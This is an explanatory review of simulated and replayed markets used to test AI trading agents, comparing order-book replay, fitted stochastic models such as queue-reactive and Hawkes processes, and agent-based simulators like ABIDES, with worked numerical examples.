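# Agent-based simulators and models fitted to recorded data as test environments for AI agents

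## The dispute and the kinds of test environment

A test environment is a simulated or replayed world in which developers run an AI agent before they let it act in the real one. It has to stand in for whatever the agent would meet there, such as other traders if the agent trades shares, other cars if it drives, or people who want a refund if it deals with customers' requests. Developers can build an agent-based model, in which many simulated participants each follow their own rule and the behaviour of the whole arises from their interactions. They can also use a recording of the real world, either to estimate a stochastic model, which is a random process that generates similar data, or to play back to the agent, which is called replay.

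Researchers disagree about how far to trust tests in agent-based simulators and in models fitted to recorded data. The clearest statement of the disagreement comes from work on financial markets, where firms have long tested trading programs on detailed records of orders.

### Why developers test in an artificial world

Trials in the real world can be slow, expensive and dangerous. Simulators are cheaper and safer, as *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) explains, and they let developers repeat a situation under controlled conditions. But an agent that did well in simulation may do badly after release if the simulator's output differs from what happens in reality, a problem engineers call the sim-to-real gap.

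Testing in simulation is an old habit in finance. Most professional investors and banks prefer to simulate a strategy before putting money at risk, according to *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019). They want to know whether it will probably make a profit, or at least not lose money. For many trading programs, though, cost matters more than profit. Balch and colleagues give the example of a pension fund that has decided to sell a large holding. If the fund sent one big sell order to the exchange, the price would probably fall sharply while the order was still filling, so its broker uses a program that splits the sale into small orders over time. A test of this program has to show how much the selling itself will cost. Brokers also use simulators to compare such programs and to show regulators that they handle clients' orders soundly, according to *Bridging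 the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026).

Developers also want to know how the agent fails, and EU law requires investment firms to find out. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) requires a firm to test a trading algorithm before deployment, in an environment separate from the one it trades in. The firm's methods must ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working under market stress. Once a year the firm must also run its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The firm must adapt its tests to the market in question, but the articles on testing do not specify how a simulated market should behave. In February 2026 ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets supervisor, issued a briefing on algorithmic trading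 that covers the use of AI and names testing among the areas where national practice had diverged.

The losses can be very large. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that a faulty code rollout on August 1, 2012 cost the brokerage Knight Capital over $460 million. The firm traded some 397 million shares and ended up with unintended holdings worth several billion dollars. A more realistic simulated market would not necessarily have caught a rollout error, but the case shows how much a trading program can lose before anyone stops it. Many more people can now run such programs. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported in September that the broker Robinhood was giving all its roughly 29 million customers access to agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models. Customers give instructions in plain English, and the agent can carry out a strategy overnight.

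### The limit order book

Following a single order shows where the kinds of test environment differ. For each share, a modern exchange keeps a limit order book, a list of unfilled buy and sell orders sorted by price and then by time of arrival. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody is willing to trade at that price. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. The best bid is the highest price that any waiting buyer offers, and the best ask is the lowest price that any waiting seller will accept. The spread is the gap between the two, and the mid-price is the point halfway between them. Traders can cancel a waiting order.

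Suppose the order book for a share looks like the "before" column below, and the agent under test sends a market order to buy 40 shares.

| Price | Side | Shares before | Shares after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.03 | sell | 80 | 80 |
| $10.02 | sell | 50 | 30 |
| $10.01 | sell | 20 | 0 |
| $10.00 | buy | 45 | 45 |
| $9.99 | buy | 60 | 60 |

Only 20 shares are on offer at the best price, $10.01. The exchange fills half of the order at that price and the other 20 shares at $10.02. The agent pays $400.60, which is 20 cents more than 40 shares would have cost at the best price. The best ask is now $10.02, the spread has grown from one cent to two, and the mid-price has risen from $10.005 to $10.01. The best ask rises further when there are gaps in the book. Noble and colleagues work through a case in which a trade uses up everything on offer at $30.02, nobody is selling at $30.03, and the best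 ask jumps to $30.04.

Any program that applies the exchange's matching rules will reproduce this arithmetic. Predicting what the other traders will do next is harder. Somebody may offer shares at $10.01 again, returning the price to where it was. Sellers may suspect that the buyer has heard good news, cancel their orders and ask for higher prices. Other buyers may follow. If the 40 shares are the first part of a purchase of 4,000, the agent's total cost depends heavily on which of these happens.

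An order's market impact is the difference between the price after the order and the price there would have been without it. Nobody can observe both prices in a real market. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019), which introduced a widely used market simulator of the same name, gives the example of a researcher who cannot both buy and not buy a million IBM shares at ten o'clock on a given morning. *Limit Order Book Simulations* (Jain, Firoozye and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, notes that each share has only one history. *EvoMarket* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes the problem in symbols. If *a* is a way of behaving in the market and *Y(a)* is the course of events that follows, the record contains only *Y(a₀)*, where *a₀* is what people really did. Testing a new agent requires *Y(a)* for a different *a*, so every test environment has to fill in that missing course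 of events.

### How each kind of environment supplies the next order

In replay, the next order is whichever order came next on the recorded day. Balch and colleagues describe replay, which traders usually call backtesting, as by far the most common method. The crudest version lets the agent trade at the recorded mid-price. It would charge $400.20 for the 40 shares, which leaves out even the cost of crossing the spread. A better version feeds the recorded messages one by one into a working order book, along with the agent's own orders. Balch and colleagues built one from an hour of data containing 86,615 messages.

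Suppose the next message in the recording is another buyer's market order for 20 shares. On the day itself, that order filled at $10.01. In the replay, the agent has already taken those shares, so the order fills at $10.02 instead. But the other buyer still sends the same order at the same moment, when a real person might have held off at the higher price. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026), which tests its trading programs in replay, also notes that replay captures an order's direct effect on the book but leaves everybody else's orders as they were.

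A stochastic model draws the next order at random, with probabilities that its developers have estimated from recorded data. In the earliest models of this kind orders arrived at constant rates whatever the book looked like, so the purchase of 40 shares would leave the odds of the next event exactly as they were. Later "queue-reactive" models made the rates depend on the current state of the book. Noble and colleagues use a version that describes the state by two numbers, the spread and the imbalance between the best queues:

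imbalance = (shares at best bid − shares at best ask) / (shares at best bid + shares at best ask)

In the example the imbalance is (45 − 20)/(45 + 20), or about 0.38, before the purchase and (45 − 30)/(45 + 30), or 0.2, after it, while the spread goes from one cent to two. To estimate the probabilities, the developers go through the recording, sort its moments by state and count:

probability of event *e* in state *s* = (times that *e* came next in state *s*) / (all recorded moments in state *s*)

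They estimate the pace of events in the same way, from the average waiting time in each state. The simulation then repeatedly looks up the state, draws a waiting time, an event and an order size, and updates the book. Noble and colleagues estimated these quantities from two years of orders in four large US stocks. In their basic model, a spread of two cents always closes before anything else happens, so the next event in the example must be a new order to buy or sell at $10.01. If a buy order came next in 600 out of 1,000 recorded moments with this spread and imbalance, the model draws a buy order with probability 0.6.

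This model doesn't represent traders separately. Its probabilities describe traders as a group and depend on the shape of the order book, regardless of whose orders shaped it. Other stochastic models don't accept outside orders. They generate a stream of artificial market data, and developers test the agent on it much as they would on a recording.

In an agent-based model, the next order comes from one of the background participants, the dozens or many thousands of simulated traders who trade alongside the agent under test. In ABIDES, they exchange messages with a simulated exchange, and each message takes time to arrive, as it would on a real network. *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation* (Shi and Cartlidge, 2023) gives some typical rules for these traders. A momentum trader buys if the average price over a short period is higher than the average over a longer one.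 A value trader estimates what the share is worth and tends to buy when the price is below that estimate. After the purchase of 40 shares, the half-cent rise in the mid-price may be enough to make a momentum trader buy, which pushes the price up further. A value trader who thinks the share is worth $9.98 has a reason to sell. Whether the price keeps rising or falls back depends on how many traders of each type the developer has put into the market and which of them acts first.

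### Written and learned participants

A background participant can follow a rule written by a person, like the momentum rule above, or one learned through training, either on recorded behaviour or by trial and error inside the simulation. Byrd and colleagues designed ABIDES partly so that learning traders could take part. They were responding to the economist Daniel Friedman, who had observed that in computer simulations of markets the researcher has to supply the traders' strategies.

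Shi and Cartlidge explain that market data are anonymous, so a researcher cannot link orders to the people who sent them or recover each trader's habits from the total flow. A researcher can still learn from such data how traders behave collectively.

Models with written rules can still use recorded data through calibration, in which developers adjust a model's parameters until its output resembles the record. For momentum traders, the parameters might be their number and the length of the periods they compare. Zhong and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a search for the parameter values that minimise the distance between summary statistics of the simulated market and the same statistics of the real one. The distinction between agent-based and stochastic models is not sharp either. Balch and colleagues fill their simulated market with "zero-intelligence" traders, simple participants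 whose orders are largely random, and Jain and colleagues report that the same label covers random processes in which orders arrive independently of one another. In practice, the two kinds of model differ in whether the simulation contains separate participants, each with its own rule, or one set of probabilities for all participants together.

### The dispute as stated in 2023

Shi and Cartlidge set out the case against each approach when they introduced a simulator that combines the two. They wrote that the objectivity of agent-based models "can be doubted", since nobody can guarantee that the simulation will behave as the real world does. The doubt arises because researchers choose the traders' rules and parameters, and others might have chosen differently. Shi and Cartlidge also mentioned a more basic worry, that simple trading rules may never capture how a real individual behaves.

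Stochastic models, by contrast, take their properties directly from historical data. Shi and Cartlidge call them "objectively grounded in reality" but object that they are not interactive. They say historical data are scarce and expensive, and that the recorded market will not react to a new strategy. A stochastic model solves the scarcity by generating as much artificial data as needed, but its market still does not react, which matters most for orders large enough to move the price.

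Balch and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction four years earlier, but they compared simulated traders with replay of recorded data instead of with stochastic models. They warned that a program trained in replay may learn to exploit price movements that would never have occurred if the market could have responded to its trades. They also said it is unclear whether a market made up of simulated traders is realistic.

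"Interactive" can mean that a simulator accepts outside orders or that it also reacts to them as the real market would. The simulator of Noble and colleagues is a stochastic model, yet a user can place orders in it, have them filled and watch the book change. It has no individual traders who might notice a pattern in those orders and act on it. A developer can find out whether a simulator accepts outside orders by reading the code. Whether it reacts to them realistically is a separate question, and this property can be called interactive realism. Realism in isolation is the resemblance between a simulator's output and recorded data when no agent under test is present. A developer can check realism in isolation against recorded data, but that data contains no reactions to an agent that has never traded.

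Developers of self-driving cars face the same choice, because replayed cars keep to their recorded paths even when the car under test has left its own. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the surrounding cars brake by a written rule, while *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces such rules with learned behaviour. In customer service, a stored conversation contains no reply to a new question from the agent, so developers use a user simulator, usually a language model that plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examine whether these simulators behave like real people.

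## The case for models fitted to recorded data

Two teams that fit the same stochastic model to the same recording should get the same parameters, because developers can write down the fitting procedure and others can repeat it.

Developers can also fit the model to part of the recording and test how well it predicts the rest. Shi and Cartlidge consider this test important. They criticise an earlier market generator, a neural network that learned to produce realistic-looking orders, because nobody can compare its prediction accuracy with that of standard models. Their own model predicts when the next order will arrive and what type it will be, so they can score both predictions.

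Stochastic models differ mainly in the information they use to make that prediction. The simplest use long-run averages, while the most complex use a long history of earlier messages.

### Constant arrival rates

In the simplest models, orders arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate, a pattern called a Poisson process. If the rate is λ orders per second, the chance of waiting more than *t* seconds for the next order is e^(−λt). At two orders per second, the chance of waiting more than one second is e^(−2), or about 14%, regardless of how many orders arrived in the previous second.

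Cont, Stoikov and Talreja published a well-known model of this kind in 2010. As Jain and colleagues describe it, market orders arrive at a constant rate, and limit orders arrive less often the further their price is from the best price on the other side. Cancellations at each price depend on how many shares are waiting there. The model is simple enough that formulas can replace simulation for many questions, such as whether the price will next move up or down.

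Real orders come in bursts. Jain and colleagues note that the gaps between orders are correlated, which a model with independent arrivals cannot reproduce. In *Simulating and analyzing order book data*, Huang, Lehalle and Rosenbaum (2013) calculated the chance that a waiting buy order fills before the price moves. A model with constant order rates gave clearly higher chances than three models whose rates vary with the order book. If the varying-rate models are right, a constant-rate simulation would overstate the performance of an agent that relies on waiting orders.

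### Orders that trigger more orders

A Hawkes process produces bursts by letting each event raise the rate of later ones. The statistician Alan Hawkes introduced it in the 1970s, and an early use was to describe earthquakes, which tend to set off further earthquakes. Bacry, Mastromatteo and Muzy (2015), in *Hawkes processes in finance*, give the rate at which events of type *i* arrive at time *t* in a form equivalent to this:

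λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼ(t − s)

The first term, μᵢ, is a constant background rate for orders that no earlier order triggered. The sum runs over every earlier event, where *j* is the event's type and *s* is the time it happened. The function φᵢⱼ gives how much an event of type *j* still adds to the rate of type *i* after a delay of *t − s*. For example, one function might describe how market buy orders trigger further buy orders, and another how they trigger cancellations by sellers.

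A common choice is φ(t) = αβe^(−βt), where α is the average number of further events that one event triggers directly, and β sets how fast the effect fades. For example, a single type of event might have a background rate of 0.2 per second, α = 0.5 and β = 2. Each event then raises the rate by αβ, or 1 per second. If there are no other events, the rate jumps to 1.2 per second and falls to about 0.34 per second after one second. Each background event directly triggers 0.5 events on average, those trigger 0.25, and so on, for a total of two events including the first. The long-run average rate is therefore 0.4 per second, twice the background rate.

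If α were above 1, each event would trigger more than one other on average, and activity would keep growing. Bacry and colleagues report that fits to real financial data often put α close to this limit. This suggests that most orders in a busy market are responses to other orders.

These models are harder to fit than constant rates. With eight types of event, there are 64 functions to estimate, one for each ordered pair. Jain and colleagues warn that the calculations are difficult and that the assumed shape of the functions can greatly affect predictions. One alternative is to let a neural network learn how past events change the rates. *Event-Based Limit Order Book Simulation under a Neural Hawkes Process* (2025) does this for 12 types of event and uses the simulated market to test market-making strategies, which post buy and sell orders at the same time to earn the spread.

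### Rates that depend on the order book

A basic Hawkes process does not account for how many shares are queued at each price, although traders can see this and act on it. Huang and colleagues based their queue-reactive model on the length of these queues. They estimated how often traders added orders, cancelled them or traded against them at each queue length, using records of two shares on the Paris exchange, France Telecom and Alcatel-Lucent, from January 2010 to March 2012. France Telecom alone had about 159,000 orders a day.

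The estimates show how traders behave on average. Market orders became rarer as more shares were available at the best price. Huang and colleagues explain that traders rush when few shares are left and wait for a better price when there are plenty. Cancellations levelled off in long queues, probably because traders with orders near the front want to keep their place. Earlier models had often assumed that cancellations rise in proportion to the queue's length.

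The estimation requires only counting and taking one average. The figures below are invented. Suppose a recording contains 10,000 moments when the spread was one cent and the imbalance was between 0.3 and 0.4, as in the earlier example before the agent bought its 40 shares. Suppose also that the next event came 0.05 seconds later on average.

| Next event | Times recorded | Probability | Rate per second |
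|---|---|---|---|
| New limit order to buy | 2,900 | 0.290 | 5.8 |
| New limit order to sell | 2,400 | 0.240 | 4.8 |
| Cancelled buy order | 2,100 | 0.210 | 4.2 |
| Cancelled sell order | 2,350 | 0.235 | 4.7 |
| Market order to buy | 200 | 0.020 | 0.4 |
| Market order to sell | 50 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

The total rate is 1/0.05, or 20 events per second, and multiplying each probability by 20 gives the rate for that type of event. These rates are the maximum likelihood estimates, which are the values that make the recorded events most probable under the model.

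The same counts show how reliable each estimate is. Huang and colleagues use the standard 95% interval for a proportion, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of recorded moments. For market buy orders this gives 0.020 ± 0.003. If the state had occurred only 100 times and a market buy order had followed twice, the estimate would still be 0.020, but the interval would run from zero to almost 0.05. Describing the order book in more detail makes each state rarer and the estimates less reliable. In one version of their model, Huang and colleagues sorted the queue on the opposite side into just four classes, from empty to large.

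Comparison with the data also showed that the simulated prices varied too little. When price changes came only from the simulated order flow, France Telecom's ten-minute volatility (a measure of how much the price varies) was at most 0.05%, compared with 0.14% in the recorded data. Huang and colleagues attributed this partly to news from outside the market, and added a parameter that redraws the whole order book after some price changes. They had to redraw the book after 85% of price changes to match the recorded volatility. In *A Novel Approach to Queue-Reactive Models*, Bodor and Carlier (2024) later got close to the real volatility without any outside news. They worked with futures on German government bonds and let order sizes depend on the state of the book, whereas the original model gave every order in a queue the same size.

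Researchers have also combined queue-reactive and Hawkes models. *State-dependent Hawkes processes and their application to limit order book modelling* (2018) lets the strength of triggering between orders vary with the spread and the imbalance, and finds that orders trigger more orders when the book is out of balance. Jain and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2019) got a better fit from a Hawkes process with queue-dependent rates than from either a plain Hawkes process or the original queue-reactive model. Two recent papers use different models for different types of order. *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (2026) uses Hawkes processes for market orders and queue-reactive rates for limit orders and cancellations. *Calibration of Passive Market Impact with a Queue-Sensitive Propagator Model* (2026) fits both kinds of model to estimate how waiting orders move the price.

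### Scoring a model on data held back

A developer can fit two rival models to the first months of a recording and compare them on the rest. The usual score is the log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gave a higher probability to what really happened. In a queue-reactive model, an event of type *e* that arrives after a wait of Δt adds this to the score:

log λₑ − ΛΔt

Here λₑ is the model's rate for that type of event in the current state, and Λ is its total rate for all events. With the figures from the table, a market buy order after 0.03 seconds scores log 0.4 − 20 × 0.03, or about −1.52. A second model with the same total rate, but a rate of 0.2 for both market buy and market sell orders in every state, scores about −2.21 for the same event. If a market sell order had arrived instead, the second model would have scored higher, with −2.21 compared to −2.90 for the first. But if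 the state behaves in the held-back months as it did before, buy orders will arrive four times as often as sell orders, and the first model, which uses the order book, will score higher overall.

Testing a fitted model on held-back data guards against a model that has merely memorised accidents of the fitting period, because those accidents will not recur in the held-back data. It also allows models with very different structures to be compared fairly. Most agent-based models have no formula for the probability of the next event, so their developers usually compare summary statistics of the simulated and recorded data.

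The score only partly shows how well a model would work as a test environment. It measures predictions one step ahead from a real history, whereas a running simulation builds on its own earlier output, so small errors can accumulate. Even the best-scoring model could respond unrealistically to an agent that trades in an unusual way.

### Neural networks that predict the next message

Some recent generators use no explicit rates and instead model market messages as a language. Jain and colleagues describe an early example by Nagy and colleagues (2023), who trained a network to predict order messages the way a large language model predicts words.

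The first step is to turn each message into tokens, the units that the network reads and writes. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026) uses four tokens per message, one each for its type, its price, its size and the time since the previous message, drawn from a vocabulary of only 53 symbols. The agent's market order for 40 shares would become a type token, a price token reserved for messages without a price, a size token that covers 33 to 64 shares, and one of 16 time tokens. *M3* (2026) instead represents orders with a vocabulary of 32,768 codes. It also gives the network a description of the order book at the start of the sequence.

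During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developers adjust it to raise the probability of the token that came next in the data. If it gave the four tokens of a message probabilities of 0.02, 1, 0.2 and 0.1, the message would have a probability of 0.0004, the product of the four. Training minimises the average negative log-likelihood per token, so developers can score these networks on held-back data much as they score simpler models.

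To simulate a market, the program draws a message from the predicted probabilities and passes it to a simulated exchange, which updates the order book. The message is then added to the history, and the network predicts the next one. *LOBERT* (2025) says that earlier generators work this way and that some of them split each message into dozens of tokens, which makes the sequences very long.

A network of this kind can pick up patterns that nobody thought to include in a list of states. However, Jain and colleagues point out that deep networks may have millions or billions of parameters and are hard to explain. A developer can insert the agent's orders into the history, but the network may not respond as a real market would, and researchers who measured such responses have found errors.

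*Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025) describes a model that keeps a separate rate for each type of event but uses a neural network to calculate the rates from several price levels and other market conditions at once. When fitted to German government bond futures, the model reproduces the square-root law of market impact, under which an order four times as large moves the price only about twice as far.

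### A simulator for four US shares

Noble and colleagues make the most practical recent case for fitted models. They published their code, so others can repeat the work.

The data cover Intel, Verizon, AT&T and Pfizer from December 2023 to December 2025, excluding the first and last half-hour of each day. All four shares trade at around $30. At this price, the smallest permitted price step of one cent is fairly large, and the spread is nearly always one cent. Fewer than 5% of trades in Pfizer took place at a wider spread, so it is reasonable to assume in the model that a wider spread closes before anything else happens. This simplification would be hard to defend for a share that usually has a wide spread.

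Noble and colleagues sort the imbalance into 21 classes. These don't distinguish one unit waiting on each side from fifty, although a single cancellation could move the price in the first case and would hardly matter in the second. They tried adding the total number of waiting shares to the state, but left it out because the probabilities changed little and each state had fewer observations. The model draws order sizes from those recorded in the same state, which lets a single trade empty the best queue. It also averages each buying probability with the matching selling probability, because even a slight difference would make the simulated price drift.

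They then simulated 1,000 hours of trading in Pfizer. New orders and cancellations made up about 97% of events and trades about 2%, as in the recorded data. Volatility also matched on average, without the redrawing that Huang and colleagues needed. Trades happened mostly when one side of the book was nearly empty, as in the real market, but slightly too often in the most extreme states. Hourly volume was right on average but varied too little, because the model has no busy or quiet days. Five-minute price changes were realistically distributed up to about five cents, but larger ones were too rare. An agent tested in this simulation would therefore face fewer sudden price moves than in the real market, which is a serious gap if the test is meant to show how it copes with stress.

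The comparison used the same two years of data as the fit, so it did not test the model on held-back data. The match in volatility is still some evidence for the model, because nobody tuned it to produce that match. A second check, in which Noble and colleagues fitted the model separately to four six-month periods, is more persuasive. The probabilities of events in each state were almost identical in all four. Average waiting times kept their pattern but shifted in level, so developers would have to re-estimate them from time to time.

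### The timing of orders

A standard queue-reactive model, like the constant-rate models, draws its waiting times from an exponential distribution. Real waiting times are distributed very differently, and for all four shares the most common gap between events was about 29 millionths of a second. Noble and colleagues interpret this as the time a message takes to travel from the exchange to a fast trader's computer and back, with the computer taking almost no time to decide.

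About a quarter of events arrived even sooner, too fast to be a reaction to the previous event. Some of these orders were close together by chance. Others probably came from traders racing to act on the same signal. Trades that followed the previous event by the shortest possible reaction time were especially common when one side of the book was nearly empty, which fits this explanation.

The simulator replaces the exponential distribution of times between events with a mixture of five bell curves on a logarithmic scale, fitted separately for each state and type of event. This does not change the sequence of events, but it affects whether the agent's own order arrives in time. If the next simulated event comes later than the round-trip time, the agent's order fills. If it comes sooner, the agent may have lost a race, and its order fills only with some probability. Noble and colleagues argue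 that a simulator without such races gives fast strategies too many fills. Public data show only the winners of races, so a firm would need its own records of missed orders to estimate the probability of a fill.

### How a fitted market reacts to the agent

A stochastic model whose probabilities depend on the order book is interactive, contrary to the charge that stochastic models are not. In the earlier example, buying 40 shares leaves a gap at $10.01 that the next simulated order must fill. A sell order returns the mid-price to $10.005, and a buy order raises it to $10.015. In a Hawkes process, a developer can include the agent's order in the sum of past events, so that it triggers further orders as any other order would.

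Huang and colleagues used this kind of reaction to compare two ways of buying a large quantity over three hours and twenty minutes. Both methods split the purchase into 20 parts and began each part with a limit order at the best buying price. The first method switched to a market order as soon as the mid-price moved, while the second kept moving its limit order to the new best price. The second did better when the parts were equal and the aim was to match the average price over the whole period. The first did slightly better when most of the buying came at the beginning and the aim was to stay close to the starting price. A limit order that stays in the queue for longer changes other traders' behaviour for longer, so the second method moved the price more, a cost that would not have appeared in replay.

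A memoryless model, though, reacts only to the current state of the order book, which does not record that somebody has just bought a large quantity. A metaorder is a large order carried out as a series of smaller ones. In real markets, its impact grows less than proportionally with its size, and part of the price change disappears after the last small order. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, impact also grew less than proportionally with size, but the price showed no significant return afterwards. In Noble and colleagues' basic model, the impact of a metaorder made up of market orders grew in direct proportion to the volume bought, and the price stayed at its peak.

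They therefore added a feedback rule. The simulator keeps a running total of recent trades, in which older trades count for less:

φ(t) = Σ G(t − tₖ) εₖ √Vₖ, with G(t) = (1 + t/50)^(−3/2)

For each earlier trade *k*, tₖ is the time in seconds, Vₖ is the size in units of a typical order, and εₖ is +1 if a buyer started the trade and −1 if a seller did. When φ is positive, the simulator multiplies the probability of market sell orders by e^(0.036φ) and rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. When φ is negative, it does the same for market buy orders.

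Suppose the agent bought four units just now, four units 50 seconds ago and four units 150 seconds ago, and there were no other trades. The weights are 1, 0.354 and 0.125, and the square root of four is two, so φ is about 2.96. Market sell orders become about 11% more likely before rescaling. If the agent stops buying, the increase falls to about 2% after 150 seconds. The extra selling slows the rise in price while the agent is buying and partly reverses it afterwards.

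Averaged over 500,000 simulated metaorders, the price showed both effects. But Noble and colleagues had chosen the strength of the rule, 0.036, to make a typical metaorder follow a curve from economic theory. The result shows that the rule can produce the desired reaction, but it is little evidence of whether real traders react this way. A firm with records of its own metaorders could fit the rule to those instead. Noble and colleagues also fitted the rule to recorded trades, by maximum likelihood, and got a similar curve with a somewhat longer memory. That version is based on data, but only on what followed trades in general, because public records do not show which trades belonged to the same metaorder.

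Two case studies show how much the feedback rule matters to a developer. In the first, the trading program receives an artificial signal that predicts the price, and it buys or sells when the signal is strong enough. Noble and colleagues made the signal predictive by biasing the simulated trades in the signal's direction. Without the feedback rule, profit kept rising as they let the program hold more shares. With the rule, profit levelled off or fell once the holding passed a certain size, because the program's own trades used up its advantage. A developer who relied on the version without the rule would let the program take positions that are too large.

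The second program buys when the imbalance is above 0.85 and sells in the opposite case. Other traders can see the same signal, so the program acts too late whenever the next event arrives within the round-trip time. Noble and colleagues ran it once with its own trades left out of φ and once with them included, and counted everyone else's trades in both runs. Including the program's trades lowered its profit, and the reduction grew with the number of shares it could hold. The maximum size of each order made little difference because few shares were available at the best price. Noble and colleagues did not compare either program's simulated profit with its profit in a live market, so the size of these reductions depends on a feedback rule whose strength they took from theory.

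## The case for agent-based simulators

Noble and colleagues had to write a separate rule to make their simulated market respond to who had been buying. In an agent-based simulator, the participants' own state can store that information. If the agent under test buys 4,000 shares, the traders who sold them have fewer shares and more cash, so any trading rule that depends on holdings will produce different orders for the rest of the day.

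*Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a market maker among simulated traders partly because replay lacks such reactions. With historical data, researchers also have to decide artificially which of the program's orders fill.

Agent-based simulators also make it easier to find out why something happened. Real order data don't show who placed each order or why. The ABIDES simulator logs every participant's actions against a common clock. If the price falls after the AI agent sells, a developer can look up who sold next and read the rule that made them sell. In a fitted model, the developer can learn only that the order book entered a state in which sell orders are more likely. With an agent-based model, the developer can also rerun the same day with a different population, for example with half of the market makers removed.

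### How ABIDES runs

ABIDES keeps a queue of messages and wake-up calls, each with a delivery time in nanoseconds. The simulated exchange is a participant like any other. A purchase by the agent under test goes like this:

1. The program takes the earliest item from the queue, in this case a wake-up call for the agent, and moves the clock to that time.
2. If the agent is still busy with an earlier calculation, the program puts the call back in the queue for later. Otherwise, the agent's code runs.
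3. The agent sends an order to the exchange. The program adds a delay for the agent's computation and another for the network, which gives the order's delivery time.
4. The program works through everything due before then, so other traders may change the order book first.
5. The exchange fills as much of the order as it can and sends a message to the buyer and seller for each fill.
6. Other traders see the new prices when they next wake up and ask for them. Their rules then produce new orders.

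A developer can give a slow program a long computation delay and see how many trades it misses, or move it farther from the exchange and measure how much worse it performs.

The simulation also needs random numbers, which could spoil a comparison between two runs. If all participants drew from one stream, one extra draw by the agent would shift every later draw and change the other traders' behavior for no economic reason. ABIDES uses its starting number, or seed, only to generate a separate seed for each participant. A developer can therefore run the same market with and without an order and attribute every difference to the order. This comparison is impossible in a real market, but it measures the order's impact only on the simulated market.

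Byrd and colleagues demonstrated this using recorded trades in IBM shares from September 30, 2008. Their 100 background traders estimated the share's value from noisy observations of those trades. At ten o'clock, one extra trader bought a quantity equal to 30% to 190% of the shares on offer near the best price. Larger orders moved the price further. The buyer's average profit rose from $2,633 for the smallest order to $12,502 for the largest, while profit per share fell from $2.14 to $1.60.

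Byrd and colleagues attribute the rising total to the buyer's own effect on the price. The profit existed only on paper because the buyer never sold the shares. A program trained in this market might learn to buy simply because buying raises the value of what it already owns.

### How a zero-intelligence trader sets a price

The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder coined the term "zero intelligence" in 1993 for simulated traders who bid at random. They wanted to know how much of a market's efficiency comes from its rules and how much from clever traders. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (Byrd, 2019) describes a later, more complex version that estimates what a share is worth before choosing a price partly at random.

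In an empty simulated market, traders would have no reason to price a share at $5 instead of $5,000. The simulator therefore generates a hidden "fundamental value", which stands for what the company is really worth:

rₜ = κr̄ + (1 − κ)rₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here r̄ is the long-run average, κ is the speed at which the value returns to it, and uₜ is a random shock that stands for news. The value can't fall below zero. Traders know the formula but don't see the shocks, and their trades don't affect the value.

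Suppose the long-run average is $100 and a trader's last estimate was $98. (These figures are invented.) If half of the gap should have closed since then, the trader starts from $99. It now receives a noisy observation of the true value, $103. The trader weighs the two figures by how uncertain they are. If the variance of the error is 1 for its own estimate and 3 for the observation, the new estimate is:

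3/(3 + 1) × $99 + 1/(3 + 1) × $103 = $100

The trader would give a noisier observation less weight. It then projects its estimate to the end of the simulation, again assuming a gradual return to the average. Since the estimate already equals the average, it stays at $100.

In Byrd's example, the trader's estimate is $100. Each trader has random preferences that make every additional share worth less to it than the one before. This trader owns one share and values a second at $99.80, 20 cents below its estimate. The simulator chooses at random whether the trader will buy or sell, and here it buys. The trader also draws a random profit margin of between 10 and 50 cents. With a margin of 25 cents, it would bid $99.55, but it checks the best ask first. This trader will accept half its margin in return for an immediate trade, so it buys at once if somebody is offering a share for $99.67 or less.

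A purchase by the agent under test can raise this trader's later bids. In the same example, if the agent had just bought the trader's only share, the trader would be bidding for a first share, which it values at $100.10. With the same margin, it would bid $99.85, which is 30 cents more than before.

But this trader never takes a rising price as a sign that somebody has heard good news, because its estimate depends only on the hidden value, which no trade can change. Real traders do make such inferences, so a market of zero-intelligence traders leaves out one of the main reasons a large order moves the price.

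### The same order in replay and among simulated traders

Balch and colleagues used ABIDES to compare replay with a market of zero-intelligence traders. In replay, they placed one market order per run, for twice the number of shares available at the best price. They tested 100 buy orders and 100 sell orders, each set at 100 different moments between 9:45 and 9:53, and compared the mid-price with its recorded path. The price jumped and then moved back. It returned to the recorded path and stayed there after sell orders, but after buy orders it moved towards that path without settling on it. In further runs with orders of between half and ten times the shares at the best price, the effects of larger orders lasted longer.

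In the other half of the comparison, Balch and colleagues simulated a market for an invented share with 100 zero-intelligence traders. They ran 100 pairs of simulations, each lasting 1,000 time steps. Both simulations in a pair used the same random seed, but in one of them an extra trader took everything on offer within 1% of the best price at step 200. They then measured the difference in the mid-price between the two at every step. This time, the price settled at a new level after the order.

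Much of this is explained by how the two environments are built. In replay, the recorded orders keep arriving at their recorded prices, which tends to pull the market back to where it was. Balch and colleagues offer several reasons for the lasting change among the simulated traders. The large order leaves fewer shares in the book, so some orders that would have filled immediately have to wait. This effect is brief because each trader cancels its old orders whenever it wakes up. Traders who accept a smaller margin for an immediate trade also respond to the new best prices. The large order also changes what the traders own and therefore what they will pay, as in Byrd's example. This change in holdings can last because the extra trader never reverses its trade.

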